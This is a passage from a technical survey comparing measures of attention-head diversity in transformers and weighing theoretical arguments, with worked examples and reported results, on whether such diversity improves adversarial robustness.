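Including comparisons of each head with itself also affects how to interpret the other two columns. Eight heads with mutually perpendicular outputs would score $\exp(-1/8)$, or 0.882, so the model without a penalty already had an average cosine of about 0 between different heads. A score of 0.997 requires an average of about −0.14, close to the lowest possible for eight vectors. These outputs therefore point slightly away from each other on average, although Li and colleagues describe them as almost perpendicular.

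Whether a negative cosine should count as extra diversity is doubtful, since a vector and its exact opposite lie on the same line. *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* avoids the problem by squaring. With $d(i,j)$ for the average cosine between two heads and $I$ for the identity matrix, its score for a layer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\bigl(d(i,j) - I(i,j)\bigr)^2,$$

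where a higher value means more redundancy. Subtracting the identity matrix removes each head's comparison with itself. The paper applies this one formula to everything a head computes. Summed over the 17 layers of a speech recogniser with eight heads, redundancy was 6.37 for attention maps, 0.53 for queries, 0.57 for keys, 0.13 for values and 0.19 for outputs. That corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.65 between the maps of two heads and 0.11 between their outputs. Part of the gap is built in, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps usually have a clearly positive cosine. Still, someone who had looked only at the maps would have called these heads highly redundant, and someone who had looked only at the outputs would have called them diverse.

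### Divergences between attention vectors

An attention vector is a probability distribution over tokens, so one can also compare two of them with the tools that statisticians use for distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

KL divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it has no upper limit. If $q$ gives almost no weight to a token that $p$ attends to, that one token can dominate the total. The speech recognition study rejected KL as a diversity penalty because training could keep increasing it and became unstable. KL works well as a test of whether one model has copied another's attention. Ponnock trained image models to imitate a teacher's attention maps and found an average divergence of 0.017 nats from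 the teacher, compared with 1.65 for models that started from the teacher's weights and then trained freely.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Pang and colleagues considered for predictions, compares two attention vectors with their average $\beta = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \beta) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \beta)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which makes it convenient for comparing heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured it between every pair of heads in BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences at once, and found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention vectors. The paper suggests this may be because BERT's training sets some attention weights to zero at random, and duplicate heads might compensate for the missing weights.

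### Similarity across layers

*Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compares layers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two attention vectors:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

The total variation distance between two attention vectors runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of attention that must move to turn one vector into the other. In a 24-layer BERT, the most similar head had a similarity of about 0.8 between successive layers, while some heads computed attention maps unlike those of earlier layers. A 12-layer image transformer showed more similarity overall.

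The result depends on which heads are paired. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compares each head with every head of the other layer and keeps only the highest similarity. Several heads can then match the same head, so two layers can score as very similar even when the heads in one are much less varied than those in the other.

*DeepViT* instead pairs heads by number, and it compares columns of the map where most measures compare rows. A row shows what one token reads, and a column shows how much one token contributes to each of the others. For head $h$ and token $t$, the similarity between layers $p$ and $q$ is the cosine of the two columns:

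$$M^{p,q}_{h,t} = \frac{A^p_{h,:,t} \cdot A^q_{h,:,t}}{\lVert A^p_{h,:,t}\rVert\,\lVert A^q_{h,:,t}\rVert}$$

In an image model with 32 layers, more than 90% of these comparisons counted as similar after the 17th layer, but the similarity between heads in the same layer stayed below 30% throughout the model. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the model was diverse across heads but nearly uniform across its deeper layers.

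Columns can also be used to compare tokens within one map, as in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022). Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of each column, so a token that receives almost no attention affects the average as much as one that receives most of it.

### Recent measures that bypass the maps

Several proposals from 2026 compare heads by their effects or their weights. *HydraHead* (2026) translates each head's contribution into a prediction of the next word. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the 16 heads favoured many different words, and the divergences between their predictions were high. The paper also reports that in many layers the least similar pair of heads has a cosine similarity near 0. This is weaker evidence, because one unusual head is enough to produce such a pair.

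*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) compares heads by which classes they separate. For each head and pair of classes, it computes the Jeffries–Matusita distance, $2(1 - e^{-B})$, where $B$ increases as the head's behaviour on the two classes overlaps less. Two heads count as redundant if they separate the same pairs of classes, regardless of their attention maps. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) averages the redundancy of the heads in each layer of a language model and finds that heads in the middle layers are more distinctive than those near the input or output.

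Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, work from the weights, so their result holds for every input. They replace each weight matrix by a matrix $U$ of perpendicular unit columns that span the same $m$-dimensional space, and measure how much two such spaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

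The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two spaces. The result is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and $m$ if they coincide. Yamagiwa and colleagues use PK to trace which earlier head supplies information to which later head. It would also correct a fault in Fokoué's Head Diversity Index, which he states is 0 when all heads have the same key matrix. If each matrix has 64 perpendicular unit columns, his formula instead gives identical heads $1 - 1/64$, or 0.98, which is almost the maximum. Dividing PK by $m$, averaging over pairs of heads and subtracting the average from 1 would give the range he intended.

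Even two measures of the same weights can identify different pairs of heads as the most closely related. In GPT2-small, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared PK with the older Composition Score, which gives more influence to directions with large weights. The rank correlations between the two measures were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. Selecting pairs that are extreme on either measure lowers a correlation by itself, so the drop exaggerates the disagreement, but the two lists of top pairs would still differ.

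### Entropy and the sharpness of one row

None of the measures so far describes a single attention vector. For that the usual choice is entropy:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and $\ln N$ when it is spread evenly over $N$ tokens, so low entropy means high sharpness. The exponential of entropy is easier to picture. It is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if attention were spread evenly over them. In the toy map of "The film was dull", every row has an entropy of 1.16, equivalent to 3.2 tokens. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides entropy by $\ln N$ to allow comparisons between inputs of different lengths.

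Much of the interest in entropy comes from failed training runs. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that unstable training and a collapse of entropy towards 0 appear together. But low entropy alone doesn't identify a failing model. In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of attention map with entropy near 0. In what they call benign collapse, each token attends almost only to itself, and training continues. In malignant collapse, the map is also low-rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns, and the model usually crashes. The rows are equally sharp in both cases, but they relate to one another differently.

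### Cross-row redundancy, step by step

Guo and colleagues measure that relation directly. Their score for one map with $N$ tokens takes three steps.

They begin by setting every weight below $\tau/N$ to 0, with $\tau = 2$, so that a weight survives only if it is at least twice what evenly spread attention would give. Without this step, the many tiny weights in a long row would add up and make unrelated rows look similar. They then average the remaining rows $\hat a_i$ into a mean row $\bar a$. Finally they take the cosine of each row with that mean and average the cosines:

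$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat a_i \cdot \bar a}{\lVert \hat a_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar a\rVert}$$

Comparing each row with the mean takes $N$ cosines, where comparing all pairs would take nearly $N^2/2$.

In the toy map $N$ is 4, so the threshold is 0.5 and only the largest weight in each row, 0.53, remains. That weight is on "film" in three rows and on "dull" in the fourth. The mean row is (0, 0.40, 0, 0.13). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with each "film" row and 0.32 with the "dull" row, which gives a redundancy of 0.79.

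This is higher than the average cosine between pairs of rows, which is 0.5, because every row is itself part of the mean. For the same reason, the score never reaches 0. For $N$ perpendicular rows of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.07 for 196, so scores from short and long inputs are not comparable. The score is also undefined when attention is perfectly even. All rows are then identical, but every weight falls below the threshold and the cosine becomes 0 divided by 0.

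Two versions of the measure are in use. The formula applies to one attention map, but according to Ponnock, the code that Guo and colleagues released averages the maps of all heads before computing redundancy. Ponnock computes it for each head separately. The two versions can give different scores. Suppose that in head 1, "The" and "film" attend only to "was", while "was" and "dull" attend only to "dull". In head 2, the two targets are swapped. Each head has a redundancy of 0.71. After averaging, every row is split evenly between "was" and "dull", and the redundancy is 1.

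### Why "overfocusing" hid two properties

The vertical stripes that Guo and colleagues called overfocusing show both sharpness and redundancy, so they gave no reason to measure the two separately. But their method penalizes only similarity between rows. It often produced diagonal maps, in which each token attends mostly to itself. This removes the stripes but can leave every row just as sharp.

Ponnock measured both properties in small image models that he trained in three ways. One group started from random weights and learned to copy a teacher's attention maps, a second started from the teacher's weights, and a third trained from scratch without the teacher. The figures are averages over three runs, and top-k mass is the share of attention that goes to a row's few largest weights:

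| model | row entropy | top-k mass | cross-row redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 3.60 | 0.418 | 0.467 |
| attention copied from teacher | 3.61 | 0.415 | 0.468 |
| fine-tuned from teacher's weights | 4.14 | 0.305 | 0.513 |
| trained from scratch | 4.34 | 0.257 | 0.584 |

If these entropies are in nats, as his divergences are, a typical row in the copied maps is about as spread out as even attention over 37 tokens, compared with 63 after fine-tuning and 77 after training from scratch. The copied attention is the sharpest of the three and also the least redundant. Ponnock had predicted, before training, that it would be more overfocused than fine-tuned attention. He was right about sharpness but wrong about redundancy, and he concluded that the prediction could not be settled as worded.

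The table doesn't establish that redundancy and sharpness are independent, because they move in opposite directions in every comparison. The copied model got both of its values from the teacher, so it adds little evidence. Some of the pattern may be arithmetic, since flat rows tend to overlap. Ponnock's later intervention provides better evidence, because a diversity penalty lowered redundancy and left sharpness nearly unchanged. He writes that no earlier work had separated the two, but Qi and colleagues had made much the same distinction a year before, between benign and malignant collapse. They were explaining crashes in training and did not study robustness. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) similarly distinguishes entropy collapse from rank collapse, in which the token vectors become alike, and notes that both can occur together.

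### Three measures applied to the same maps

Three hypothetical layers, each with two heads, process the sentence "The film was dull". In every row of attention weights, one word gets the largest weight and the other three share the rest equally.

| layer | largest weight | where head 1 puts it | where head 2 puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | each word on itself | each word on itself |
| B | 0.91 | all words on "film" | all words on "dull" |
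| C | 0.55 | "The" and "film" on "film", the others on "dull" | "The" and "film" on "film", the others on "was" |

Averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two heads over all rows, and averaging redundancy and entropy over both heads, gives:

| layer | divergence between heads | cross-row redundancy | row entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

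Layer B is the most diverse by the divergence between heads but the least diverse by redundancy, which ranks layer A as the most diverse. Layer C is the most diverse by entropy, if spread-out attention counts as diverse. The rankings differ even though each number is correct. An attacker who could disrupt only the word "film" would completely disable one head of layer B and leave the other almost untouched. In layer A, the damage would fall mainly on one row of both heads.

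### Which measure suits which question

| question | what to compare | measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do heads attend to different tokens? | the same row in different heads | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Do heads pass on different information? | outputs of different heads | squared cosine |
| Has one model copied another's attention? | matching heads in the two models | KL divergence |
| Do later layers repeat earlier ones? | each head and its best match in the other layer | total variation distance |
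| Do all tokens rely on the same few tokens? | rows of one map | cross-row redundancy, per head |
| Does each token rely on only a few others? | each row by itself | entropy |
| Do several sub-models all differ at once? | the same row in every sub-model | determinant |

Any comparison of attention maps should also report entropy, because sharpening alone can change these scores, just as it changes the determinant. If the largest weights in layer B were 0.55 instead of 0.91, the divergence between its heads would fall from 0.52 to 0.12, even though every word would still attend most to the same target as before.

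## Theoretical arguments for and against a link to robustness

The simplest argument that diversity improves robustness is about voting. When three sub-models classify an input by majority vote, an attacker has to mislead at least two of them with the same perturbation. This is no harder than misleading one if all three have the same weaknesses, but if their weaknesses differ, the two that are still right can outvote the one that is wrong.

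Suppose each of three sub-models misclassifies an input under 10% of the permitted perturbations. If the failures are independent, a random perturbation fools all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, so a majority vote fails on 2.8% of perturbations. If the sub-models are identical, the vote fails on 10%.

Voting can also do better or worse than either figure. If no perturbation fools two sub-models at once, the vote never fails. But suppose that 5% of perturbations fool sub-models 1 and 2, another 5% fool 1 and 3, and another 5% fool 2 and 3. Each sub-model still fails on only 10%, and no two fail on the same set, yet the vote fails on 15%. The argument therefore requires that two sub-models rarely fail on the same perturbation, which is a stronger condition than failing on different sets of perturbations.

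### Larger ensembles and correlated failures

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove general versions of the voting argument. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that fit the same data about equally well. Their probabilities run over random inputs, each with its own perturbation, where the example above used many perturbations of one input. If $k$ models fail independently, each with probability at most $p < 1/2$, then

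$$P(\text{majority fails}) \le \bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^k.$$

For $p = 0.1$ the right-hand side is $0.6^k$, so it shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows. The exact probability for eleven such models is about 0.03%.

Correlation between the failures removes most of this guarantee. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most $\rho$, Hsu and colleagues derive a bound that approaches

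$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1/2 - p)^2}{\rho\,p(1-p)}}$$

as the number of models grows. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this is about 10%, which is no better than a single model. The bound is an upper limit, so a real ensemble could do better, but the theorem no longer promises that adding models will help much.

An attacker can also make the failures more correlated. Two models may fail independently on random noise, but someone attacking the vote looks for perturbations that fool several models at once. Hsu and colleagues accordingly do not claim that any one diversity metric guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

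### A small share of failures is not security

Even if sub-models fail independently, a 2.8% failure rate is reassuring only if perturbations arrive at random. An attacker who tries 1,000 random candidates can expect 28 to fool the vote, compared with 100 for a single sub-model. The chance that none succeeds against the vote is less than one in a trillion. On average, the first success takes 36 attempts instead of 10, so this crude attack needs about 3.6 times as many attempts against the vote.

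The problem is clearer with robust accuracy, which counts an input as lost if the attack finds even one perturbation that works. Suppose that for every test image, 2.8% of the permitted perturbations fool the ensemble. Random noise would leave accuracy at 97.2%, but a thorough attacker would reduce it to 0. Eleven independent sub-models would lower the share to 0.03%, but an attacker who tried 10,000 perturbations could still expect about three successes.

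The vote is secure against such an attacker only if no permitted perturbation fools a majority. Making these perturbations rarer helps only if they become too hard for the attacker to find.

### Does different attention lead to different failures?

The voting argument is about failures, and attention diversity is about where a model reads from. Whether one leads to the other depends on how a small change in the input reaches the output. For one query token, the attention output is $c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. If an attacker changes another token $k$, whose vector is $x_k$, the product rule gives

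$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_k} = \alpha_k\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x_k} + \sum_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_k}\,v_j.$$

The first term is the effect of the changed token's value, scaled by the attention it receives. The second is the effect of shifting the attention weights themselves. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the two in trained image transformers and found the second typically about 20 times smaller. They measured this on a single natural image, but the result suggests that attention weights largely determine which tokens a layer is locally sensitive to.

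This is probably the best theoretical case for diverse maps. Suppose that in the first layer, sub-model 1 attends only to "film" and sub-model 2 only to "dull". If we ignore the second term, a small change to "dull" would alter sub-model 2's attention output but not sub-model 1's.

However, this separation does not last through the rest of the network. A skip connection carries each token's vector past the attention layer, so the changed vector for "dull" still reaches the later layers of both sub-models, which mix the tokens again. PAD's sub-models also share nearly all of their weights, so they are likely to process the changed vector in similar ways. Two sub-models could therefore make the same mistake even if the determinant for their attention vectors is near 1.

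Conversely, two sub-models with identical attention maps but different value matrices can respond to the same perturbation in opposite ways, which is the kind of difference the voting argument depends on.

### Gradient diversity and confidence margins

A stronger theory starts from the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input. Hsu and colleagues show why in the simplest case, a linear classifier with weight vector $w$. The margin is how far the classifier's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. If an attacker computes a perturbation of length $\eta$ against another linear classifier $\hat w$, the margin of $w$ falls by

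$$\eta\,\lVert w\rVert\cos(w, \hat w).$$

The attack does not transfer at all if the two weight vectors are perpendicular, and it transfers fully if they are parallel, even when the classifiers put their boundaries in different places and so disagree on many inputs.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind PAD, extend this idea to ensembles of nonlinear models in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. They wanted guarantees because adaptive attacks had broken many defences whose robustness had been tested but not proven. An ensemble is $r$-robust at an input if no perturbation shorter than $r$ changes its prediction. Length is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels, whereas many attacks limit the change to each pixel.

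Let $m_j$ be the confidence margin of model $j$, meaning its probability for the correct class minus its probability for some wrong class. The theorem assumes that every model is $\beta$-smooth, so that the gradient of each class probability changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. For $N$ models with equal weights in the average, the ensemble is $r$-robust if, for every wrong class,

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla m_j \Bigr\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j \;-\; \beta r.$$

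The proof is a short Taylor expansion. A perturbation of length $r$ can lower the average margin by at most $r$ times the length of the average gradient, plus $\beta r^2$ for curvature. The prediction cannot change if the average margin is at least as large as that sum, and dividing this inequality by $r$ gives the condition. Replacing $-\beta r$ with $+\beta r$ gives a necessary condition for an ensemble to be $r$-robust.

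Diversity affects the left-hand side, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The table shows this for three hypothetical models in a two-class problem, each with a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1. The last column gives the shortest perturbation that flips a majority vote, assuming the margins are linear.

| angle between gradients | length of average gradient | guaranteed radius, β = 0 | guaranteed radius, β = 0.5 | shortest attack on a vote |
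|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 120° | 0 | no limit | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Diversity helps in every column, but curvature cancels much of the gain. In the linear case, voting gains less from diversity than averaging does, because an attacker against voting can ignore one model and concentrate on the other two.

The table also shows that the determinant would be a poor measure of diversity among gradients. Three perpendicular gradients have the highest possible determinant, 1, yet a step against their sum lowers all three margins at once. Three gradients at 120° to one another lie in a plane, so their determinant is 0, and no small step can lower all three margins. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses this property to define a diverse ensemble, requiring that no perturbation have a negative inner product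 with every model's gradient. Linearly independent gradients cannot meet this condition, because some perturbation always lowers every margin by the same amount, and the gradients of three models over thousands of pixels are normally linearly independent.

Yang and colleagues' theorem gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for certified robustness, and both limit the length of the average gradient. The two sets of conditions coincide only when $\beta$ is 0. Diversity is one way to shorten the average gradient, but identical models with short gradients would satisfy the conditions just as well, and larger margins can make up for a lack of diversity. The theorem is therefore somewhat weaker than the paper's claim that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness.

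*Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) gives another, much weaker guarantee for averaging. It proves that at least one member has a robustness bound no higher than the ensemble's, which means only that averaging is no worse than relying on the weakest member.

### From the theorem to trained ensembles

Ordinary neural networks can have very large $\beta$, which makes the guaranteed radius close to 0. Yang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the input and average the outputs. They prove that with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged probabilities are $(2/\sigma^2)$-smooth. Since a margin cannot exceed 1, the sufficient condition can then hold only up to a radius of $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, which is about 0.71 for $\sigma = 1$, the largest noise level in their CIFAR-10 tests.

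The guarantees in their experiments cover larger radii because they come from a different calculation, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and converts the share that fall in the predicted class into a radius. For example, if that share is at least 97.7%, the certified radius is at least $2\sigma$. The theorem inspired the training method but does not certify these larger radii.

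The method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), penalises the length of the sum of two models' margin gradients and rewards large margins. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Yang and colleagues report the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of 1.5:

| model | certified accuracy at radius 1.5 |
|---|---|
| one model | 21.9% |
| average of three | 24.2% |
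| average of three with DRT | 30.3% |

Simply averaging three models therefore gained little. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 28.2% to 30.4%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 55.2% to 49.8%. The paper describes the method as "lightweight", but this understates the computation it needs. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that DRT starts from fully trained models, trains them for another 150 epochs and needs extra memory for the input gradients.

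These results support the theory behind DRT but do not isolate the effect of diversity, because the penalty also shortens the individual gradients and a separate term raises the margins. They are also weak evidence about attention, because all the networks were convolutional and had no attention maps. The theorem would apply to an ensemble of transformers, but it does not involve their attention maps. It would support map diversity only if training for diverse maps were shown to shorten the average margin gradient.

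### When one region draws most of the attention

Another argument is that low diversity between the rows of one attention map makes a model easier to attack. If nearly all tokens attend to the same token, an attacker who controls that token influences nearly everything the head passes on. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that with dot-product attention, an attacker can easily cause such concentration by altering a small region of an image.

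They explain this geometrically. In trained models, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. No key is then especially close to the queries, so attention is spread over several tokens. If one token's key moves towards the query cluster, it becomes the best match for almost every query at once.

The softmax amplifies this shift. If one token in a 196-token image scores 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same, it gets 43% of the attention. If it scores 10 points higher, it gets 99%. In a controlled setting with random inputs, Lovisotto and colleagues found that a smaller perturbation could concentrate attention when the query and key weights were larger, the vectors had more entries, or the inputs' average was further from zero.

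Trained image transformers tend to have these properties. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard model, training raised the largest singular value of the combined query and key weights from 0.8 to 61. The largest singular value is the most a matrix can stretch a vector, so when it is this high, a small change in a token can cause a large change in its attention scores.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested attacks that control one small square in a corner of the image. When the square covered 0.5% of the image, a standard attack with momentum reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1%, and an attack that also targeted attention reduced it to 0.1%. For a version that takes larger images, where the square covered 0.17%, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 13.2% and 1.9% respectively. Most of the damage therefore occurred without targeting attention, although targeting it made a clear difference for the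 larger images. ResNet50, a convolutional network, kept 49.0% accuracy under the standard attack with the square in the same corner.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that an image transformer's last-layer attention collapses onto a single patch after an adversarial perturbation. It studies whether explanations read from attention maps remain stable, which is separate from accuracy.

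Concentration is a reason to want low cross-row redundancy, but only if the redundancy stays low under attack. A model whose rows differ on clean images may still have a cluster of queries whose attention one altered key can attract, and measuring redundancy on clean images cannot rule this out. Diverse heads might offer some protection, because a token that attracts all queries in one head may not do so in another. Whether this protection is enough depends on how much the final prediction relies on the heads the attacker can redirect.

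### Differential attention: when differences add up

In all the arguments so far, the model adds or averages the things that differ. Differential attention, the core of a 2025 design called the Differential Transformer, subtracts one map from another. Each unit computes two maps from separate queries and keys and applies their weighted difference to a shared set of values:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

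The factor $\lambda$ is learned and usually starts at 0.8. Subtracting one attention map from the other removes the attention to irrelevant tokens that they have in common, much as noise-cancelling headphones remove background sound. This might also make the model more robust.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it often does the opposite. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The gradient of the difference has squared length

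$$\lVert g_1 - \lambda g_2\rVert^2 = \lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\lVert g_2\rVert^2 - 2\lambda\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert\cos\theta.$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, the last term becomes positive and the map reacts more strongly to a small perturbation. The same arrangement would be ideal for averaging. For two gradients of length 1:

| angle between gradients | length after averaging | length after subtraction with λ = 0.8 |
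|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.20 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.80 |

Subtraction can increase sensitivity even when the gradients are not opposed. If a standard map would have a gradient as long as $g_1$, the difference is more sensitive than the standard map whenever the angle between the two subtracted maps' gradients is above about 66°.

In ordinary multi-head attention, the output projection can also give a head's contribution either sign, so a layer may effectively add some heads and subtract others. Two heads that respond in opposite ways to a perturbation could therefore cancel its effect or double it, depending on their signs. Measures computed from the attention maps alone cannot distinguish these cases.

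The algebra is sound, but it does not show that opposed gradients occur in practice. Takahashi and colleagues reason that subtraction sharpens attention only if the first map rises where the second falls, so training should favour opposed gradients. This is plausible, though cancelling shared noise seems to require the maps to respond alike. Their measurements support the prediction. Opposed gradients were dominant in single-layer image models, and in a differential version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they were most common in the first layer.

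Takahashi and colleagues also try to bound the ratio of the two designs' local Lipschitz constants, which measure the largest change in a map's output per unit of input change near a given input. Their proof divides one upper bound by another, which does not give a valid bound on the ratio. The case that differential attention is more sensitive therefore depends on the gradient formula and the experiments.

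### What the experiments found, and what happens with depth

Takahashi and colleagues trained small image transformers with standard and differential attention on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Among one-layer models, attacks succeeded more often against those with differential attention on both datasets. The differential version of CLIP was also consistently more vulnerable on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, while the gap on ImageNet was small. Restarting the attack from several random points raised the success rates but did not change which design was more vulnerable.

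Varying the initial $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 gave a less tidy result. With changes of at most one grey level per pixel, the attack success rates were:

| initial λ | attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 42% |

If the gradients are opposed and their lengths are fixed, sensitivity should keep rising with $\lambda$. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the fall after $\lambda = 0.8$ to excessive cancellation. The experiment can't confirm that explanation or rule out others, because $\lambda$ changes during training and may affect everything else the model learns.

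Stacking layers reversed the result on CIFAR-10 for the smallest perturbations. With perturbations of one grey level, attacks on differential attention succeeded less often as depth increased from 1 to 12 layers, and the deeper models were more robust than standard ones. At four grey levels, attacks had high success rates against both designs.

Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal by noise cancellation that accumulates over layers. Let $L_{\text{DA}}$ and $L_{\text{base}}$ be the average sensitivity of a differential and a standard layer, and $\alpha$ the factor by which cancellation shrinks a perturbation. Their bounds after $D$ layers are

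$$(\alpha L_{\text{DA}})^D \quad\text{and}\quad (L_{\text{base}})^D.$$

They conclude that differential attention is more fragile up to some depth and more robust beyond it. But both bounds are powers with depth as the exponent, so they do not cross as depth grows. If $\alpha L_{\text{DA}}$ is smaller than $L_{\text{base}}$, the differential bound is lower from the first layer on, and if it is larger, the bound is higher at every depth.

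The bounds would cross only if cancellation became stronger with depth. If it began only in the second layer, with $L_{\text{DA}} = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $L_{\text{base}} = 1$, the differential bound would be $1.5 \times 0.9^{D-1}$, which falls below the baseline bound of 1 at the fifth layer. The analysis assumes that $\alpha$ is below 1 and does not derive its value, so for now it offers only a possible explanation for the effect of depth found in experiments.

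The effect may also depend on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, with four layers, attacks of one grey level succeeded 28.2% of the time against differential attention and 23.1% against standard attention. At four grey levels, the rates were 63.2% and 64.9%. Takahashi and colleagues describe this as the same trend as on CIFAR, but differential attention had no advantage against small perturbations, where their theory predicts one for deep models. Four layers may be too few for that advantage to appear on this dataset.

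### Robustness from the geometry of attention

Some theories trace robustness to the shape of attention without requiring attention maps to differ. *Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Teo and colleagues, 2024) treats an attention layer as a form of regression. The keys are positions in a space, and the values are noisy measurements of an unknown function at those positions. The output for a query estimates the function at the query's position by averaging the measurements, with more weight on nearby ones.

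Standard attention treats every direction in this space as equally important. If the function barely changes in some direction, however, stretching the neighbourhood that way brings in more measurements without much distortion, and averaging over more of them reduces noise. Elliptical Attention does this by replacing the score $q \cdot k$ with

$$\sum_i m_i\,q_i k_i,$$

where each $m_i$ is at most 1 and estimates how much the function varies along coordinate $i$. Differences along unimportant coordinates then have less effect on the weights.

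Nielsen and colleagues prove that a change $\epsilon$ in the query alters the output by at most

$$\Bigl(\sum_j \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_j^2 M^2)}\;\lVert v_j\rVert\Bigr)\lVert\epsilon\rVert,$$

where $M$ has the $m_i$ on its diagonal and each $K_j$ is a diagonal matrix that depends on the keys. With two coordinates and $K_j$ equal to the identity, lowering $m_2$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the square root from 1.41 to 1.00.

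A smaller bound of this kind is not always better. Setting every $m_i$ to 0 would reduce the bound to 0, but the layer would then attend evenly to all tokens regardless of the query. The bound also assumes fixed keys and values, whereas a real attack on the input usually changes them too. Experiments are therefore needed to support the theory, and Nielsen and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness than standard attention on language and image tasks.

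The Elliptical Attention paper also proves that, in expectation, token vectors approach a fixed vector more slowly in its design than in a standard transformer. The design should therefore keep tokens more diverse as well as make the output less sensitive. In this account, both effects come from reduced noise, so finding them together would not show that diversity causes robustness.

*On the Ricci Curvature of Attention Maps and Transformers Training and Robustness* (Farzam, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2024) treats an attention map as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. Ricci curvature, a concept from geometry, assigns a number to each link. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which uses a related version of this curvature, interprets a positive number as a sign that information has alternative routes and a negative number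 as a sign of a bottleneck.

Farzam and colleagues report a proof that lower curvature makes gradient descent converge faster and a result that more frequent positive curvature improves robustness, so a designer would have to trade training speed against robustness. They propose a training term that adjusts the curvature and report experiments consistent with the theory.

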